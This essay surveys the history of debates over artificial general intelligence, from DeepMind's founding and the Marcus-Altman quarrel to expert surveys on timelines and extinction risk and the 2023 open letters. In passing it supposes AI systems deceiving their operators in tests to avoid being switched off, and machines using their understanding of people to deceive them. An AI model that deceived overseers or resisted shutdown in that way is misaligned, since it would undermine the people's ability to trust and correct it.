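
Legg had written a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million.

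Sam Altman's memories of 2014 are hard to reconcile with Google's purchase of DeepMind that year. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," he told Bloomberg, as Fortune (2025) reported, adding that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. In a transcript on The Singju Post, he recalled that he and his colleagues came very close to not starting OpenAI in 2015, when AGI seemed a pipe dream and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead. Many academics may have avoided him, but Google had already paid a large sum for a laboratory that pursued AGI openly.

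Altman said in Y Combinator's *How To Build The Future* that OpenAI declared from the very beginning that it was going after AGI, when "you weren't allowed to say that". In their December 2015 announcement, the founders wrote of "human-level AI" and said it was hard to predict when it might come within reach. They did not use the term "AGI", which became central to the company's charter in 2018. Altman may well be right about what the founders intended, but they were more careful in public than he remembers.

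### The Singularity Institute and overpopulation on Mars

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which later focused on making superintelligence safe, long before anyone could build it. Critics often mentioned that he had never attended high school. They also mocked Roko's basilisk, an argument about a punishing superintelligence that was named after the LessWrong member who posted it and that Yudkowsky had banned from the site. In November 2014 the cartoonist Randall Munroe joked on his site xkcd that he was working on a superintelligence that would torment everyone who had failed to make fun of the Roko's basilisk people. Few LessWrong members seem to have believed the argument, but it was all many outsiders knew about them.

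In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told a conference that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He didn't rule out dangerous AI, but he thought it was too far away for anyone to do useful work on it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people were already trying to build such machines, and that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Russell's comparison is fairer to the people who were worried, but neither one shows how far away the danger is or how long it would take to prepare for it, which is what Ng and Russell disagreed about.

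In 2012 an outsider, Holden Karnofsky, criticised the Singularity Institute without ridiculing it. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donating to the institute. He thought it had achieved little and had neglected the possibility of AI that works as a tool, answering questions without pursuing goals of its own. LessWrong members rated his post among the highest on the site, and the institute's director accepted several of his points about how it was run. Karnofsky later became much more worried about AI, and in 2017 the foundation he ran gave OpenAI 30 million dollars.

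The institute also had more influence than the jokes about it suggested. Hassabis met Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute had helped found. In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky presumably didn't welcome the credit, because he thinks these companies are likely to kill everyone.

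### The sceptics become the targets

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay in the magazine Nautilus called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Marcus, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, later listed what he had argued:

- Making networks bigger was not everything.
- Nobody had a serious solution to compositionality, the problem of working out the meaning of a whole from its parts.
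- Language models would go on making things up.
- They would remain unreliable.
- Misinformation would not be solved soon.
- Language models would not lead to AGI, so the field needed a new approach.

In April 2022 Altman tweeted that he wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". He named nobody, but Marcus, in *Things are so desperate at OpenAI*, took this as aimed at him, and says that Altman also called him a "troll". In December Altman mocked the "stochastic parrots" paper by tweeting "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". A researcher who rolled his eyes at Legg in 2010 risked little. By 2022 the people doing the mocking ran some of the best-funded laboratories in the field, and their jokes could influence what students chose to study.

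The insults also made it easy to argue about the essay's title and ignore the list. A reader correctly told Marcus that deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022, since GPT-4, released a year later, was a significant advance on GPT-3. But GPT-4 still generated made-up claims, as Marcus had said language models would. His opponents often answered that the next model would fix the current one's errors. That answer is compatible with a claim about the current model, but both sides tended to argue as if it weren't.

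In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander put Marcus's test questions for GPT-3 to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with GPT-3's 63. Alexander asked whether the child's mistakes meant that the child lacked a model of the world, or only did badly what adults do well. One child is weak evidence, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that a wrong answer shows a whole faculty is missing. The same year, Alexander bet one of his readers that by June 2025 an image generator would be able to draw scenes such as a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, with every detail in the right place. He won, which counts against the strongest reading of Marcus's point about compositionality, at least for pictures.

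In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 at even odds that AI would not reach AGI by 2029. He proposed five tests, including working as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. Musk did not accept the bet.

Marcus also mocked his opponents in return. When Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, Marcus compared him to the head of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose leaders had deceived investors. Altman replied that he respected Marcus's "commitment to the bit", according to Futurism. Marcus's comparison implied that Altman didn't believe his own forecast, but the forecast could be wrong even if Altman believed it.

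### What they lost

By November 2023, Altman and Marcus disagreed less than their insults suggested. Altman told the Cambridge Union that language models could still improve considerably, but that reaching AGI would take another breakthrough. Marcus had said much the same eighteen months earlier, in the last item of his list. The dispute over whether such a breakthrough has since happened is partly about words. Bennett classes o3 as a hybrid because it combines a trained network with a structured reasoning process. Marcus had long called for hybrids of networks and symbolic reasoning, but someone who regards o3 as simply a language model with more training will not see it as a concession to him.

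People who had read only the words "hitting a wall" in the title of Marcus's essay stopped listening to him when they saw GPT-4, although his warnings about invented facts would have been useful to anyone about to rely on the model. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he quoted the essay's closing appeal for "open-hearted collaboration" between fields, which few of his critics mentioned.

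The researchers who walked away from Legg probably lost the most. They were right that nobody in 2010 knew how to build AGI, and their narrow projects supplied most of the methods that companies later used. But by dismissing the subject, they let a few enthusiasts and their investors decide what AGI meant and which risks deserved attention. They also missed a forecast that has held up better than most. Legg said in 2022 that he had always put the odds of AGI by about 2030 at 50 per cent. His blog post from the end of 2011 supports this, with a mean estimate of 2028.

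Ng, Legg and Altman each based their impression of what most AI researchers believed largely on the people they happened to meet. By 2016 the two sides were arguing over surveys instead.

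## Disputes over what the experts believe, 2016 to 2026

In September 2016 MIT Technology Review published an article by Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni complained about news coverage of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the surveys of researchers that Bostrom cited in it. He had run his own survey and said that few of the people who should really know considered AI a threat to humanity.

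*Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), by the research group AI Impacts, records Etzioni's poll. In March 2016 the main American AI association, AAAI, sent Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant work, and asked them in a single anonymous question when "we" would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 6 expected it in ten to 25 years, 54 in more than 25 years, and 20 never. Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and treated the 74 Fellows in the last two groups as unworried.

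Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell was one of the 54 who had ticked "more than 25 years", and had been warning about the danger for years. Climate scientists also worry about harms that are decades away. Bostrom had not claimed that superintelligence was close, either. He thought the researchers in his own surveys put too little probability on late dates.

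This settles the main point against Etzioni, but Dafoe and Russell overreached too. They suggested that his headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Yet Fellows who expected it in thirty years and those who expected it in five hundred had to tick the same box. They also called his survey inferior to Bostrom's. Its single question was cruder, but 41 per cent of the Fellows answered it, a higher response rate than Bostrom got from the most eminent people he approached.

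Etzioni had also quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised to Bostrom, who accepted the apology, and agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. Etzioni didn't answer the objection that he had asked the wrong question.

### The survey behind Bostrom's book

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the survey that Etzioni distrusted. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to about 550 people in four groups. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, because they thought the terms "AGI" and "singularity" would put some people off. They also asked how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

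| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |
| Everyone | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 31% |

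Müller and Bostrom reported that experts put the chance of a bad outcome at "about one in three", though the most cited authors among them put it closer to one in five. People at the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies and pulled the overall figures towards an early arrival and a bad outcome. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who ran a larger survey, criticised the sample in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) because only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts and the AGI group had been the most likely to respond.

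The two surveys agree well on dates. The most cited authors gave even odds of human-level machines by 2050, and even odds that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Anyone who held those opinions in 2016 would have answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

The two surveys agree less well on "never". A quarter of Etzioni's Fellows chose it, but only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the chance would never reach 50 per cent. Etzioni had asked about a higher level of ability, which may explain part of the difference. Some sceptics also refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote talk at the philosophy conference, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of those who hadn't replied to find out what such people thought, and got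 three answers.

### Two questions that should have one answer

Dafoe also worked on a bigger survey, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four editions of it. She and her colleagues write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, and ask when two milestones will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. The first is high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines being able to do *every task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is full automation of labour, defined as machines being able to do *every occupation* better and more cheaply.

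| Survey taken | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In 2023, the date experts forecast for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 69 years later than the date they forecast for every task. The two dates should be about the same, with the one for occupations slightly earlier if anything, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A machine that examined patients, read scans, cut, stitched and talked to families better and more cheaply than a surgeon would be the better surgeon.

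Different people gave the two dates. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 respondents about tasks and another 774, chosen at random, about occupations. With groups that large, chance differences between them could hardly produce a gap of 69 years, so something about the questions must have caused it.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. The occupations group also first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. (The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics.) Thinking of particular jobs that are hard to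 automate may have pushed their dates back. Some people may also have pictured employers actually replacing everyone, despite the instruction to consider only whether it was feasible.

The way the researchers combine answers could make this worse. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50 per cent. If a third of the group thinks some job will practically never be automated, the other two-thirds must reach an average of 75 per cent before the whole group reaches 50, which can take decades longer.

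A smaller change of wording also moved the dates. Half the respondents named the year by which there would be a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 2040, 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point at 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 comes from giving the two versions equal weight.

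In aggregate, respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task in 24 years, but to solve a famous open problem in mathematics only in 27. These forecasts seem inconsistent, since solving that problem is one of the tasks.

Changing the definition, by contrast, sometimes makes little difference. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asked when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is a lower bar than doing every task, but the combined date was 2060, almost exactly what AI Impacts got in 2016 and 2022 when it asked about every task. Many respondents seem to have a rough date in mind for "human-level AI" and to give it regardless of the exact definition. Readers also confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review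 that warns about the effects of wording, attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to AI Impacts' results.

AI Impacts has kept its survey's wording almost unchanged, so changes between editions are easier to trust than any single date. The largest move toward earlier dates came between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The date by which machines were expected to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. But the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers apparently changed their general outlook much more than their opinion of what machines would do next.

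### Asking about danger

Grace and colleagues also asked two groups different versions of a question about human extinction. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The other group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Psychologists have found that people make the same mistake in many other settings, judging an outcome with a stated cause to be more probable than the outcome alone.

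People without practice in estimating small probabilities can be swayed much further. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk as nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of some other rare events. They think researchers, who are used to numbers, may be less easily swayed.

Even with the wording fixed, survey results can support opposite headlines. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything were more likely than bad ones. In the same survey, 58 per cent, including many from the first group, gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

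Researchers had become more worried by the latest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment had risen to 10 per cent and the average was about 18 per cent, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But 83 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and only 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, and only 3 per cent named existential risk. As Portfolio says, the findings are compatible, because people can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still be more preoccupied with other things.

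The word "catastrophic" also causes confusion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The 272 experts surveyed judged that 18 out of 24 risks from AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, which sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts figures when the definition is left out.

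Worrying about AI also does not necessarily mean wanting to slow it down. In December 2024, 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents said that faster progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 34 per cent said slower progress would. That balance may have shifted since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

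### Why the experts disagree

In 2025 an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey that critics of the AI companies have quoted since. Of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun on method. It doesn't show that the respondents thought AGI impossible or far away, since they might have expected somebody to find a better approach soon. How to interpret the result also depends on whether "current approaches" includes systems like o3, which some people count as hybrids.

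Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what lies behind such disagreements in *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The experts broadly saw AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least worried were also the least familiar with the arguments. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off.

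Field's survey can't show whether knowing the arguments makes experts worry more. People who already worry are also more likely to read the arguments, and people who find the first few pages silly are likely to stop. A better test would ask researchers unfamiliar with the arguments for their views before and after reading them.

Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical that it would lead to explosive growth. Researchers in the companies can see unreleased systems, which gives them better evidence, but they may also own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. The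 academics may be reluctant to believe that a few companies have overtaken them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. In the survey it published in June 2026, a system counted as AGI only if it outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. Assuming AGI arrived by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

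People who quote "2050" often omit the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If the chance of that is 80 per cent, and half of it falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. This figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The bar for AGI is also very high. A system could do most office work better than most office workers and still fail because the best tenth of translators or tax lawyers outperform it.

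Asking experts to predict the panel's views also caused confusion. In an earlier round, members estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert said 23 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it that. A critic who writes as titotal objected, and the institute corrected its report, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

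### What a survey of experts can establish

In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but only 15 per cent of the people approached had replied. The share among everyone approached could in principle have been anywhere from about 6 per cent, if none of the non-respondents agreed, to 91 per cent, if all of them did.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the truth is unlikely to be near either end. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents received 50 dollars, which should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so not many quit when extinction came up. People who had hardly thought about the effects of superhuman machines gave the same median risk, 5 per cent, as everyone else. These are good reasons to think the result did not come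 from a few campaigners. But a median of 5 per cent from people who had hardly thought about the question is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

The results could also be too cautious because of who is missing from the survey. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less. Portfolio notes that their researchers are therefore probably underrepresented in the latest edition. Field and colleagues found these researchers less sceptical of explosive growth.

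Some conclusions hold whatever the non-respondents think. About a thousand published AI researchers told Grace and colleagues in 2023 that the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction was at least 10 per cent. Etzioni's article had given readers the rough impression that only outsiders who don't understand the technology worry, and these answers contradict it. Grace claims only that her survey shows experts are not confident that AI is safe, even if their estimates are unreliable.

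A survey can't establish that machines will reach any particular level in 2042 or 2098. Knowing how neural networks work doesn't make someone good at forecasting, and experts have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI specialists put the chance at about 9 per cent and superforecasters at about 2 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by then the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on at least one benchmark. They expected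 AI to succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

Other forecasters have done better, which weakens the case for correcting every expert date by moving it forward. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a forecasting exercise for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for machines surpassing people at every mental task was 2030. This accuracy doesn't clearly favour early dates, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 and those who expected them later. Both groups can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about how well a high score predicts the ability to do a job.

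Some experts think nobody should give numbers. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported in November 2026 that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and another group said people know far too little to make an estimate. In most surveys, people with that last view must either invent a number or, like Dreyfus, decline to take part.

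Forecasters can be more informative by saying what would change their minds. In the study that METR reported in 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a threefold speed-up at 8 per cent, but at 18 per cent if AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers can test whether AI does so, and anyone who accepts the superforecasters' reasoning could use the result to decide which way to revise their own forecast.

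## The open letters of 2023 and the split between AI safety and AI ethics

In 2023 many AI researchers signed open letters about what companies and governments should do about AI. Within days, the first letter made public a quarrel between people who work on AI safety and people who work on AI ethics. The safety group tries to prevent future systems from escaping human control or causing some other catastrophe. The ethics group studies the harm that existing systems do, such as unfairly rejecting job applicants, and who suffers it. Both groups distrusted the AI companies and wanted stricter rules.

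### Four texts in three months

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and has since collected 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Elon Musk were among the first to sign. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development is getting blasted*.

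Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) replied three days later. The four had written the "stochastic parrots" paper together, and their statement appeared on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded after a dispute over the paper ended her job at Google. The one-sentence extinction statement followed in May. In June the investor Marc Andreessen attacked both groups in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his firm, a16z.

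| Text | Main demand | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit | AI companies, or governments if the companies did not act quickly |
| DAIR reply, March | Make clear which media are synthetic, disclose training data and model designs, and hold builders accountable for what their systems produce | Regulators, with a say for the people most affected |
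| Extinction statement, May | Give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Not specified |
| Andreessen's essay, June | Let companies, start-ups and open-source developers build AI as fast as they can | Governments, mostly by keeping out of the way |

The pause letter, which no major AI company followed, covered more present-day problems than its reputation suggests. Its questions about machines spreading propaganda and taking over all the jobs came before its question about nonhuman minds that might replace us. It also called for watermarks to identify synthetic media and for liability for harm caused by AI. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) added that the letter was not calling for a ban on all AI research or on systems already on the market.

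"Stochastic Parrots" is the first work cited in the letter's notes, and its authors did not welcome the citation. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter also cited *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, who had tried to bring the two fields together. They described how existing AI could make known dangers worse, even without human-level machines. Shiri Dori-Hacohen also objected to the letter, complaining that important but less dramatic risks did not get "Hollywood-level attention".

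The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit organisation, kept its statement to 22 words. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might help. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. The three company heads had not signed the pause letter. The statement did not commit signatories to any policy, so it was easier to sign but gave governments very little guidance.

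### Andreessen's charge of a cult

Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He borrowed economists' distinction between Baptists, who supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol harmful, and bootleggers, who supported it because they made money from illegal sales. In Andreessen's view, sincere people who fear AI are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are those who stand to profit from new rules, such as big companies that want protection from competitors.

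Andreessen also called AI risk a "cult". He copied a definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, and inserted AI into it in square brackets. Others had made the same kind of comparison about Kurzweil. Andreessen was just as scornful of AI ethics, and summed up its message as "If the murder robots don't get us, the hate speech and misinformation will."

Andreessen admitted that it isn't enough to question people's motives, and he gave two arguments about the danger itself. One was that AI cannot want to kill anyone because, like a toaster, it isn't alive. But a chess program plays as if it wanted to win, even though it isn't alive. People who fear extinction are worried about goals of that kind, which don't require life or feelings.

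His other argument was that nobody had said what would falsify the prediction of disaster. This is harder to answer, since nobody could confirm human extinction after it happened. But people who expect a disaster could name earlier signs. For example, they might predict that systems will deceive their operators in tests to avoid being switched off, and agree to worry less if the systems don't.

### The Munk debate

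At a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Beforehand, 67 per cent of the audience agreed with the proposition and 33 per cent disagreed, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds.

The voting system broke down at the end, so people voted later by email. Early accounts put agreement at 61 per cent after the debate, but Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points, which implies a final vote of 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules because they had gained votes, although nearly two-thirds of the voters still agreed with their opponents. An unknown number of people voted by email, so a three-point change could easily be chance.

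LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but denied that it was a threat, because he expected engineers to build it so that it stayed under control. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that engineers would do that work. They were describing the danger without the safety work that LeCun took for granted.

Melanie Mitchell voted no for a different reason. She thought nobody would build such a system in the foreseeable future, and that speculating about it took attention away from misinformation and bias. She also argued that a really intelligent machine would understand what people want. That is probably true, but the machine could use that understanding to deceive them, as a skilled con artist does.

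Some spectators also confused forecasts of superhuman AI with forecasts of extinction. One summary of the debate reported that Bengio put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. A commenter under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, evidently Bengio himself, wrote that the figure was actually for superhuman AI arriving at all, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop where most people knew little about AI safety.

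### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The complaint became common enough that the philosophy paper *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) treated it as one of the standard popular objections.

Gebru and her co-authors had made a stronger claim, that the pause letter addressed "none of the ongoing harms" from AI. They listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. The letter did leave out workers and data, but it touched on the other two harms. Gebru and her co-authors had praised its proposal for watermarking synthetic media a few lines earlier, and they also agreed with its line that unelected technology leaders should not make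 decisions about AI's development.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in his press release to the complaint that extinction risk distracts from present harms. He said governments should address both immediate risks such as misinformation and the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. Worrying about one problem doesn't stop people worrying about another, and someone could equally say that biased hiring software distracts from malaria. How much attention extinction deserves depends mainly on how likely it is, and calling it a distraction doesn't establish that likelihood. A one in ten chance would deserve a great deal of attention, even if other causes got less, while a one in a billion chance would deserve almost none.

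Still, people might have a limited capacity for concern. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

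Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, because each participant saw a few headlines and answered straight away.

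The experiments were also about the general public, whereas many critics worry about officials and funders, who have limited time and money to divide among AI issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

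Governments' actions offer some evidence for both sides. In November 2023 Britain held an international summit on the risks of the most advanced AI, and more than a hundred organisations signed a letter complaining that it had sidelined the workers and communities most affected. The following year, the European Union adopted an AI Act that regulates present uses such as hiring and policing as well as the most powerful models. Neither case shows what governments would have done if nobody had warned of extinction.

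### Is it marketing?

When a company says that its product might end the world, investors may conclude that it is extremely powerful, and lawmakers may respond with licensing rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Andreessen and many AI ethicists agreed on little else, but both suspected AI companies of exploiting fear in this way.

Critics of the letters had reasons to be suspicious. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to require licences for powerful models, and a month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. Musk signed the pause letter weeks after registering his own new AI company, xAI. His foundation had also given the Future of Life Institute about 4.2 million dollars in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer.

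But these people did not all stand to gain from the same thing. A six-month pause would have helped Musk catch up and reduced OpenAI's lead, so the pause letter is very unlikely to have been an advertisement for OpenAI. The extinction statement could more plausibly have been one, since the company heads could sign it without giving anything up. But Meta's leaders were building the same kind of product and didn't sign it. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers, and people such as Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years before companies had chatbots to sell.

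A motive to exaggerate the danger is a good reason to ask for evidence from people who don't share that motive, just as Kurzweil's marking of his own forecasts is a reason to look for independent assessments. But the motive doesn't show that the danger is small. If it did, we would also have to discount Andreessen's reassurances, because he invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter regulation.

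### The TESCREAL argument

The DAIR reply attributed the pause letter to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism". Longtermists believe that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time, partly because so many people might live in it. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres extended the accusation in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven movements:

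- **Transhumanism**, the use of technology to overcome human limits
- **Extropianism**, a version of transhumanism from around 1990 that emphasises endless progress
- **Singularitarianism**, the hope of bringing about a good singularity
- **Cosmism**, which looks forward to minds spreading through space
- **Rationalism**, the community around LessWrong
- **Effective altruism**, which tries to do the most good with a given amount of time or money
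- **Longtermism**

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and hopes, and that they grew out of early twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think this inheritance explains why the same circles include both people racing to build AGI and people warning that it could kill everyone. In their account, both groups believe AGI will decide whether humanity reaches utopia.

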